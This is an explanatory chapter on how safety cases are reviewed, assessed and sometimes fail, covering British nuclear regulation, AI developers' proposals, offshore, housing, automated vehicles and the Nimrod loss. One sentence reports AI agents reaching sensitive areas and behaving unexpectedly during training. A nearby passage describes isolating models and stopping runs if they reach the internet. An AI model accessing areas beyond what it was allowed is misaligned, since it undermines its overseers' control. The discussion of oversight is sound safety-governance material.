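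Every British nuclear site licence requires the operator to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. ONR's inspection guide *LC 14*, named after the licence condition, describes what inspectors should look for in those arrangements. Suppose a power station wants software to replace the old relays that start its emergency cooling.

The operator first assigns the safety case to a category, which determines how much checking it gets. The category depends on the harm that could follow if engineers planned or carried out the work badly, not on the risk calculated in the case. Otherwise, a case where a mistake made the risk look tiny would skip the checks most likely to find the mistake. Emergency cooling would be in a high category, so this case goes through every step.

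| Step | What happens | Typical record |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Qualified engineers write the case, with help from the staff who will use and maintain the software | The case, its supporting documents and proof of the engineers' competence |
| Peer review | Other engineers check the list of hazards, the assumptions and the methods | Their comments and the authors' replies |
| Independent nuclear safety assessment | People from outside both the authors' group and operations assess the case in depth | A report, with a decision on each finding |
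| Nuclear safety committee | Senior advisers, some of them independent of the operator's business, consider the case | Minutes and written advice |
| Approval | Managers decide whether the work may start | A signed approval, with any conditions |
| Audit | Independent staff later check a sample of the work and the records | An audit report and a list of corrections |

The later steps are meant to find different problems from the earlier ones. A peer reviewer might notice that the safety case leaves out power cuts. The independent assessors might ask whether one software fault could disable every cooling circuit at once. ONR expects the committee to judge the "health" of nuclear safety across the whole organisation, so its members might ask whether the station has enough people who understand the new software. ONR explains that the licence requires at least one independent member at every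 meeting.

Inspectors pay attention to what the operator did about each finding. If the operator accepted a criticism, the safety case should have changed, and if it rejected one, it should have written down why. If every comment is simply marked "noted", inspectors can tell that somebody read the case but not whether the comments led to any improvement.

The auditor can then compare these records with the station itself. She might pick five promised corrections and check whether engineers made them, or check whether the installed software matches the version in the safety case. The operator must also re-examine the whole case periodically, and ONR would want a strong justification for an interval of more than ten years.

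A clean audit doesn't guarantee that the reviews were good. ONR cautions that an operator can follow all its arrangements for the safety committee and the committee may still be ineffective. An auditor can easily check that the independent member attended, but would have to read and understand the minutes to learn whether that member asked difficult questions.

### How reviewers gain and lose independence

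Internal reviewers and auditors depend on the organisation for their salaries, so they are never completely independent of it. The organisation can still make it easier for them to give unwelcome answers. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), a voluntary guide from the British nuclear industry, recommends that people outside the operating line report on safety to the directors. These people need a way to take a concern past their own managers. It also recommends that a senior leader, such as the chair or chief executive, endorse their authority to "go anywhere, look at anything", including the organisation's less independent checks.

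An organisation can undermine these arrangements without abolishing them. If the head of assessment reports to the project director, their promotion depends on someone whose project is delayed by every serious finding. A project team can also hand over only selected documents, or deliver hundreds of pages two days before the meeting. ONR suggests that inspectors ask whether reviewers have enough time, and whether staff under pressure treat the review steps as defences or as obstacles.

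It is hard to find a reviewer who is both competent and independent. The engineer who best understands the cooling software probably helped to design it, while someone with no stake in the project may not be able to follow the details. Operators can hire outside specialists, but a contractor who hopes for more work from the same client may be less independent. ONR expects operators to assess contractors' competence before, during and after the job. The Nuclear Institute's *Peer Review Forum* lists the use of people with niche skills among its topics.

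Reviewers can also lose independence by suggesting a better argument, because if the authors adopt it, the reviewers will be judging their own idea when the case comes back.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the work. The nuclear safety committee only advises, so managers may decide against it. But managers must approve the case before the work begins. By then the assessors' findings and the committee's advice are on record, so a manager who goes against them cannot later claim not to have known about them.

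### Proposals for AI developers

Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed a simpler sequence in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), when AI developers had little experience of safety cases. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers such as the board then receive it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the argument convincingly shows otherwise.

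Buhl and colleagues wanted the safety case to record that the developer had kept to its own safety framework, and also to explain why keeping to it makes the risk acceptable. For example, if the framework allows the release of any model that scores below a certain level on a cyber test, an auditor can confirm the score, but a reviewer has to ask whether the level is low enough. Buhl and colleagues identified the lack of people and procedures for this kind of review as one of the main obstacles to using safety cases.

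Internal auditors have worked in ordinary companies since the 1930s. They examine how well an organisation governs itself and controls its risks, and they report directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that AI developers already paid outsiders to test particular models and certify their security, but saw little evidence of checks on the wider organisation or on compliance with safety frameworks.

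Their design allows for audits at three levels. A model-level audit examines, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do. A system-level audit covers the surrounding controls, including who can access an unreleased model and whether the monitoring works. A governance-level audit checks whether the safety committee meets, whether it receives bad news and whether anyone can override a decision not to release a model.

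Model-level audits give the most direct information about danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Governance changes slowly, so conclusions about it stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who tested models once a year would miss roughly two out of three releases, while a yearly check of the safety committee might be enough.

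The model-level audit also overlaps with internal review, because deciding whether a test represents real danger means judging the argument, which a nuclear operator would leave to its independent assessors. An AI company could give both the audit and the review to one department, but it would then need someone else to check the quality of that department's reviews.

A company could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. The executive can see secrets that the company would not show to outsiders, and the outsiders add credibility. More access improves audits but increases the risk of leaks, so the company might let auditors study sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time.

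Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking their risk management and report the results to the board or a similar body. This gives them a reason to consider an internal audit department, though the code does not require one. The proposal has not been put into practice, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge earlier concerns that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

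### OpenAI's guidelines and reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a pause in training its newest models after AI agents gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly.

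*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese business news site, gives the fullest account of the review process. The documentation must explain how the developer discourages bad behaviour during training and how it confines and monitors the model. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any of whom can veto the training run. They include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

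These steps resemble a nuclear operator's reviews, but the veto is stronger than a safety committee's advice. It also gives the head of safety more power than a vote would, because the other two named reviewers both come from research and could outvote them. How much the dissent report adds will depend on who chooses its author and whether that person works for the leader who wants the run to continue.

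The guidelines make the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also tempt them to play down an incident.

Some of the guidelines support audit as well as review. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do. It also wants auditors to have enough access to verify the safety case, and it wants internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, to be able to see it. The developer should have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

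Starting during training partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who objected that AI developers begin their safety work too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides the rest of a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to customers. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

The safety argument has to change as a model moves from research to internal use to release. In research, it can rest largely on isolation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Once employees use the model in their work, isolation no longer supports the claim that it is safe, and OpenAI relies more on testing whether the model behaves as intended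 and on watching it closely. After release, the company must also deal with misuse by large numbers of customers.

These reviews supplement an older procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company confirmed in May was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees the decisions. Because the group only advises, its role is closer to that of a nuclear safety committee than to that of the executives who can veto a training run.

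OpenAI was still putting the September guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are better evidence of its intentions than of how its reviews work. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from three former safety employees, raises doubts about one condition for honest review. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed it to the company's oversight bodies in October 2026, the week after OpenAI dismissed all three. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme.

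In their letter, the dismissed employees write that staff used to be able to disagree openly, and that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They believe they acted within the company's norms, and the letter gives only their side of the dispute. If staff are afraid to speak, their fear would weaken the dissent report in particular, because an employee who fears dismissal can meet the requirement by raising only minor objections.

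### When AI writes or reviews the safety case

Language models can quickly produce a plausible safety case, and can also comment on one. In its 2026 guide to safety cases, ONR wants the case to disclose where and how the operator used AI to produce it, including for drafting text, putting together arguments and carrying out safety analysis. The operator must also supervise the work closely enough to be sure that it is suitable and does not reduce safety.

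Disclosing which parts of a safety case a model wrote helps reviewers decide where to look. When an engineer writes that two failures are independent, a reviewer can ask how she knows. If a model wrote the sentence and nobody investigated the claim, that question may have no answer, however confident the wording. ONR expects the operator to understand its own safety case, including the assumptions, so a manager cannot satisfy the regulator by saying that software wrote it.

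Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, measured how well language models review assurance cases. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers. The models reviewed each case for clarity, correct notation, sufficient detail and weaknesses in the argument. With three styles of instruction and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

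The models also scored each case from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely wrong). Their average scores looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they rarely agreed about particular cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nine of the 12 values were below zero, and the highest was 0.15, so a company could have got a different verdict by choosing a different model.

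One of the researchers then graded the reviews, again with 1 as the best score. Detailed instructions helped a lot, but the models were generally more useful for checking notation than for criticising arguments. With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.55 for usefulness on notation and 2.7 on weaknesses in the argument, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.85 and 3.2.

The pump case used the same label for two different claims, which made them easy to confuse. The claim about delivering too much of the drug had no support, while the claim about delivering too little did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first claim lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both did. All four models sometimes invented details or overlooked unfinished branches. They also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not given them, a criticism that is of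 little use to an author who has those documents.

Yu and colleagues concluded that models could assist human reviewers but not replace them. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The study also had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so the grades depended on one person's judgement. A company that wants to rely on a newer model could plant known errors in old safety cases and count how many the model finds.

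Independence would remain a problem even with better models. If a company uses the same model to write and review a safety case, whatever led the model to overlook a hazard the first time may do so again, much as damp on a shared circuit board disabled both the pump's motor controls and its cut-off. If an AI developer asks a new model to review the case for that model's release, the review would also depend on the model being trustworthy, which the safety case is partly meant to establish.

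## How regulators assess a safety case

After an operator has approved its own safety case, the regulator may also examine it before deciding whether the work can go ahead. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, publishes its instructions to inspectors, so outsiders can follow its method step by step. The example here is the power station described earlier, whose operator wants software to replace the relays that start its emergency cooling.

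### The licence conditions

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may run a reactor without a licence from ONR. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary by barristers, explains that every site licence includes 36 standard conditions. Three of them create most of the duties concerning safety cases:

- Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases.
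- Condition 15 requires the operator to review and reassess its safety cases periodically.
- Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must also identify the limits within which the operation is safe.

These limits become operating rules. For example, if the cooling case assumes that at least two of the station's four pumps are working, a rule might require staff to shut down the reactor when only one is.

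Other conditions apply to particular stages, such as construction or a change to an existing plant. ONR can demand a safety case before a new plant starts up, and can forbid the operator to start it without ONR's consent. ONR doesn't assess everything it receives, and usually chooses what to assess by how much it affects safety. For example, it would be likely to assess new software for emergency cooling.

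### Expectations first, then samples

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) sets out the assessment method for ONR's specialist inspectors. The final assessment has to cover the version the operator has formally approved, though an inspector may start on a draft if time is short.

Before reading much of the case, the inspector works out what it should contain. For the cooling software, she might expect it to cover a power cut, a fault that disables every copy of the program, and a technician who forgets to switch the system back on. Dallas recommends this because omissions are often the most serious flaws in a case, and the document seldom mentions them. An inspector who began with the operator's list of hazards could easily miss the ones left off it.

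She then reads the main claims and arguments and samples the rest, mostly the parts that are important, new or uncertain. Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector follows a narrow topic through every level of detail. She might take the claim that cooling starts within ten seconds, find the test report behind it, and then check how the testers knew that their simulator behaved like the real plant. If time runs short, she should take fewer samples rather than shallower ones.

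On a site inspection, three or four samples are generally enough, according to Dallas. A simple calculation shows what so few can reveal. Suppose an inspector picks four claims at random and traces each one fully. If 30 per cent of the claims have poor evidence, her chance of finding at least one of them is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

If only 2 per cent have poor evidence, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Inspectors improve the odds by looking where trouble is likely, and when they find a weakness they take more samples to see how far it extends. Sampling is still much better at detecting careless work throughout a case than at finding one bad claim in an otherwise good case.

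A case this complex needs several specialists, and dividing the work creates another way to miss problems. The software and electrical inspectors might each assume that the other is checking the backup power supply. Dallas therefore wants the specialists to agree at the outset who covers what. ONR can also hire outside experts, but only its inspectors may make the regulatory decisions.

### Questions and verbal answers

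Suppose the inspector asks whether the engineers tested the final version of the software, and one of them says yes. The whole case depends on the answer, so she should ask for the record. If there isn't one, the station may have to repeat the tests. On a minor matter, such as whether a spare part is in the store, she can accept a spoken answer if the answer is a plain fact and the speaker is in a position to know it. The minutes should then name the speaker, partly to remind them that they are answering for the operator.

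Operators often ask what would satisfy the inspector. She can explain the law and describe good practice, but the operator has to devise the solution. She also has to resist pressure to hurry. She may assess a case sooner because of a construction deadline, but she can't assess it less thoroughly.

### What an adequate case looks like

In June 2026 ONR published TAG-001, a new guide for its inspectors on safety cases. It lists nine qualities of an adequate case, along with signs of trouble that ONR has seen in practice. The table gives a selection.

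| Quality | What the inspector looks for | Sign of a poor case |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The case matches the plant as it is now | It ignores the combined effect of many modifications |
| Usable | Staff can find and understand what they need | The main document is full of detail, and claims are hard to trace to evidence |
| Complete | It covers every fault, hazard and way of operating, including shutdown | The authors added the argument that risk is low enough after the decisions were made |
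| Evidential | Someone can check the evidence for each claim | Expert judgement replaces evidence, and nobody has challenged it |
| Robust | The plant has layers of protection suited to the hazard | Probability calculations make up for weak engineering |
| Integrated | It accounts for other plants and services | It relies on outside power or water without enough evidence |
| Balanced | It states its weaknesses and uncertainties | It has a "good news culture" and explains problems away |
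| Forward-thinking | It considers ageing, waste and eventual dismantling | It treats an old plant as if it were new |
| Implementable | It sets out the rules, maintenance and training that safety depends on | These requirements are scattered through the text |

Inspectors should not insist on any particular notation, so a case written entirely in prose can pass if the reasoning is clear.

Many of these qualities are matters of degree, and inspectors usually judge them against "relevant good practice", methods that ONR has already found good enough to meet the legal duty. An operator may do something different if it can show that the result is as safe. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a new ONR policy emphasising that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice.

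### The report and the permission

The inspector records her judgement in an assessment report and rates the case green, amber or red. Green means that any faults are fairly minor, and Dallas expects most operators to get a green rating most of the time. If the case is amber, ONR considers withholding permission until the operator improves the case. If it is red, ONR withholds permission, and orders a shutdown if the case was meant to justify keeping a plant running.

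The rating applies to the case as the operator formally submitted it. If the station left power cuts out of the case and added them only after the inspector objected, ONR might eventually grant permission, but the rating would still reflect the omission. ONR would also want to know why the station's own reviewers had missed it.

The inspector responsible for the permission then uses the specialists' reports to decide whether the work may go ahead. The records have to be good enough to defend that decision years later, at a public inquiry or in court. The inspector would have to show that a reasonable person with the right qualifications could have made the same assessment, not that the plant was safe.

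The operator has a heavier duty than the regulator. Permission removes a legal barrier to the work but, as with any outside review, leaves responsibility for safety with the operator. Under ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the licence holder cannot delegate that responsibility at any point in the plant's life. This also makes practical sense, because ONR has read only a sample of the case, while the operator has all of it, employs the people who wrote it and controls the plant every day. If permission transferred the responsibility, the operator would have less reason to keep looking for hazards once the inspector was satisfied.

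### Checking the plant against the paper

A plant can differ from its safety case, because engineers may not have built what the designers intended and staff may not do what the authors assumed. Inspectors therefore check specific features on site. If the cooling case claims that technicians test the software every month, an inspector might ask for the records from three months. She should choose the months herself, because otherwise the station could pick its best ones. If she finds staff aren't following the procedures in the case, the site inspector decides whether to take enforcement action.

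The periodic review under Condition 15 is a broader check, normally done every ten years. The operator checks whether the safety case still describes the plant, whether the equipment will last until the next review, and how the plant compares with modern standards. *LC 15*, ONR's inspection guide for this condition, states that the comparison is with standards for new plants. The operator must make any reasonably practicable improvements, but an old station doesn't have to match a new one in every respect.

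A review of a large installation can take five years. Typically, the operator has a plan ready about two years before submitting the review to ONR. ONR may then do its own assessment, giving findings after about nine months and a decision after a year, and the operator finishes the remaining work within about three years. If the review can't justify another ten years of operation, the operator needs an adequate interim safety case and a plan for a safe shutdown. In its October 2026 annual report, ONR called for improvements to the review at Sizewell B, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

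### The 2026 reset

TAG-001 came out of a government campaign to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. A taskforce on the subject, led by the economist John Fingleton, objected to the way the industry produced safety cases. According to its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), operators added detail and complexity to avoid being challenged by regulators. Both sides then hired consultants to cope with the result, but the consultants had little reason to simplify it. The cases became so long and technical that their users could lose sight of the main dangers.

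Some of this caution may rest on guesswork. One operator told the taskforce that it had turned down a cheaper modular construction method, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it. The regulator said nobody had asked. But to let people speak openly, Fingleton did not cite the individual responses behind the criticisms, so readers can't tell how common such problems are.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to the taskforce, went further and called safety cases in general "excessively detailed". The government promised short, practical documents that operators own and understand.

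ONR then replaced two older guides, one on the content of safety cases and the other on periodic reviews, with TAG-001. ONR removed a lot of repetition but says it made no fundamental change to the standard a case must meet. The only new subject was artificial intelligence. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers doubt that any of ONR's changes so far amount to a "radical reset" and point out that a case must still contain enough technical detail to satisfy ONR.

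Whether shortening a safety case makes it worse depends on what the authors cut. The power station could drop the history of its old relays and three repeated descriptions of the pumps without making anyone less safe. It could also move test results from the main report into supporting files, which would help readers but leave the full case just as long. If it cut the analysis of faults that could disable every copy of the software, the case would be easier to read but incomplete. A page-count target doesn't distinguish between these changes. It might even encourage authors to remove the admitted weaknesses, since the argument reads more smoothly without them.

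Some regulatory work adds little. ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* (2016) found that the operator EDF needed approval for every change to an approved operating rule, however minor, which created unnecessary work for both sides. Removing that kind of approval is easier than changing how engineers write. Mike Finnerty, the chief nuclear inspector, told S&P Global that the reset would need a "mindset shift by regulators and industry".

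The new assessment principles, on which ONR (2026) consulted from July to September, may bring a more substantial change. The existing principles set a level of radiation below which inspectors would not normally press for improvements. For a member of the public near a site in normal operation, that level is 0.02 millisieverts a year, and the draft raises it to 0.1. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

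The standard assumption is that each sievert adds a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer. On that assumption, the old level corresponds to a risk of one in a million a year, the boundary of HSE's "broadly acceptable" region, and the new level to five in a million. Critics of the assumption think it exaggerates the harm from very small doses, and Fingleton considered the old level far too cautious. The operator would still have a legal duty to reduce risk, but ONR would stop asking about it sooner. ONR plans to publish the final principles by the end of 2026.

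Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study energy policy at the University of Sussex, oppose the wider programme. In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that it rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down safety risks. Neither side has much evidence yet, because operators have barely begun to write cases under the new guide.

### Offshore oil and gas

Offshore installations still need an accepted safety case, a requirement introduced after Piper Alpha. The duty falls on the operator of a production platform and on the owner of an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a mobile drilling rig. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) defines both roles.

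Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied with the company's case for how it will control major accidents. The company must get acceptance again for any major change, and review the whole case at least every five years.

The offshore system also includes a check that has no direct equivalent in ONR's licence conditions. The company must list the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, and the equipment meant to prevent or limit one, such as gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. An independent specialist then examines whether each item is suitable and stays in good condition. The specialist must not check anything they have been responsible for, and the company must record any reservations they express about the list.

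Independent verification gives the regulator evidence about far more equipment than its own inspectors could examine. But the company chooses and pays the verifier, so the arrangement has the same weakness as a nuclear operator hiring its own reviewers. Also, if the company leaves a valve off the list of equipment to be verified and the verifier doesn't notice, that valve may go without an independent check.

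People outside the nuclear industry also complain about the length of safety cases. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Another of its complaints is that inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. Some variation is hard to avoid when each inspector chooses what to sample, but it makes operators more likely to add material just in case.

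### High-rise housing in England

After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, the Building Safety Act 2022 extended safety cases to residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The person or organisation mainly responsible for the building, often its owner, must assess the risks of spreading fire and structural failure and explain in a safety case report how it manages them.

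The Building Safety Regulator calls on those responsible for existing buildings to apply for a building assessment certificate. These buildings are usually occupied, unlike a reactor waiting to start, but residents don't automatically have to leave if the regulator refuses the certificate. The owner has to correct its failures, and the regulator can take enforcement action if the owner doesn't.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of the quality of safety cases. To get a certificate, a building's owner must satisfy the regulator that it is meeting several duties, including reporting serious incidents, involving residents in safety decisions and handling their complaints. An owner with a sound argument about fire could therefore be refused for lacking a proper complaints system. Only the reasons for each refusal can show whether the safety case report was at fault. A certificate records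 that the owner was meeting its duties at the time of the assessment, and doesn't guarantee that the building is safe.

### Automated vehicles

A nuclear safety case normally concerns one site, but an approval for a self-driving car can cover thousands of identical vehicles. A software error would be in all of them, and an update could change overnight how they all drive. Regulators therefore want to know about the company as well as the car.

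In January 2026, a United Nations working party agreed the text of a regulation for automated driving systems, which do all the driving under stated conditions. The regulation requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The approval authority assesses the case and audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how the company finds hazards, controls changes and learns from incidents. Tests on tracks and public roads check the manufacturer's own results. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety problems to the authority.

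The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine an assessment of the manufacturer's documents with an audit, tests and reports on vehicles in use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicles drive, and sets the aim that they be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information from them. The United States has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles without first getting federal approval of a safety case, but since 2021 its road safety agency has required them to report certain crashes.

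Reports from the road can reveal hazards that nobody imagined during testing, but they arrive after people have been exposed to those hazards. A company may also not recognise that a near miss is worth reporting. Auditors can reduce this second problem by reviewing the company's procedures and checking how staff decide which events to report.

### What regulators read, check and take on trust

All four regimes require the company to explain why its system is safe, and the company remains responsible for safety after the regulator has agreed. The regimes differ mainly in how the regulator tests the explanation.

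| Regime | What the regulator reads | What it checks itself | What it largely takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The main argument and samples of the evidence | Selected equipment, records and working practices | Evidence outside the samples |
| Offshore oil and gas | The safety case for the installation | Selected arrangements, during inspections | Much of the independent verifier's work |
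| High-rise housing | The safety case report and documents about other duties | Selected evidence about the building and its management | The condition of parts that nobody has opened up |
| Automated vehicles | The safety case and the company's safety procedures | The company's practices and some driving tests | Most simulation results and incident data |

Regulators cannot repeat all of a company's work, because they would need nearly as many engineers as the company. They reduce their dependence on trust by choosing their own samples and demanding original records, and some regimes make it a crime to mislead them. These methods work best against carelessness and dishonesty. They help less when the company has honestly overlooked a hazard, because its records will be consistent and its staff will answer truthfully.

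## How safety cases fail, and whether they reduce accidents

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet by 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

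### The hazard on XV230

A duct carried air at about 400 degrees through a bay at the bottom of the fuselage, close to the fuel system. Manufacturers had created the danger in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling. On earlier flights, fuel had escaped through a valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in again through the joints. The next most likely source was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes. The crew could not reach the bay to fight a fire.

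*MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, points out that if the fuel came from an overflow, nothing on the aircraft broke, because the valve and the duct both worked as designed. A failure modes and effects analysis can easily miss such an accident, so the engineers also had to ask which parts were close to each other.

### How three organisations approved it

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's makers, did the first two phases of the safety case under contract. The Ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems' part alone took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

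Unlike the allergies missing from the infusion pump's hazard log, the danger of a fire around the duct was listed, as hazard H73, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly. The company left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the impression at the 2004 handover meetings that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company accepted full responsibility and apologised for failings in its use of its own procedures.

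The project team put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said they had graded the explosion "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

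Three organisations had signed off the hazard, but the later approvals added very little because the project team relied on BAE Systems and QinetiQ relied on both.

The case also contained plain errors of fact, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual lists:

| What the safety case said | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the area | The area had no such system |
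| The duct was hot only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these. But in a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped write the case, and that very few people there knew it existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

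### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To people who already assume an aircraft is safe, an open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork, and they see no need to check the bay for a fire extinguisher.

Thirty years of flying is evidence, but it didn't support that conclusion. The permanent refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half that time, the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting older. The record also included warnings. Besides the leaks, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress.

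The project team was also under great pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years while its staff supported wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A 1998 report had warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety. Notes of a meeting about the report describe its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

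This makes it hard to say how much the safety case as a method is to blame. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* slightly overstates the point when it says the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The design flaws were decades older than the safety case, and a team this distracted might have missed them under any system. The safety case did make things worse in one way, by giving people a false reason to stop looking. Haddon-Cave called such documents "positively dangerous" but still recommended that the Ministry keep safety cases, and in 2017 he described them as invaluable when properly used.

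### The same faults elsewhere

Railway safety cases had already shown some of these faults. After the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, Lord Cullen, who had also led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard that operators wrote safety cases mainly to comply with the regulations. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Operators who write mainly for a regulator have little reason to make the document useful to drivers or mechanics.

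Haddon-Cave complained that people writing military safety cases in general set out to argue that the equipment was safe, instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Kelly described one way this happens, which he called the "apologetic safety case". A team starts the case after the design is final, finds a problem that would be too expensive to correct, and writes an explanation of why it doesn't matter. Starting earlier helps because the engineers can still change the design.

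Length can also hide gaps. Haddon-Cave blamed some of the length on consultants who needed to justify their invoices, and complained that safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Diagrams don't necessarily solve this, as he had seen some in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long. A short diagram can be just as misleading. Kelly gave the example of the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", supported only by a reference to the hazard log. In the Nimrod's case, a reader would have had to open the log to learn that two in five hazards were unresolved.

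The most damaging fault may be relying on outsiders to understand the system as well as to write the safety case. Consultants sometimes wrote safety cases for types of military aircraft they had never seen. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Cullen that using outsiders to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". That was one official's experience, and outside specialists can know things that the operator doesn't. But the operator needs staff who can tell whether the specialists are right. Kelly noticed that organisations put more effort into finding people who can write a safety case than into finding people who can criticise one.

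### Fallacies in real safety cases

Nimrod is a single case, and investigators chose it because it ended in disaster. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning. They judged the frequency of fallacies to be "significant" and found that the mistakes followed common patterns. In a later paper with the same title, Greenwell and colleagues argued that removing such fallacies is essential.

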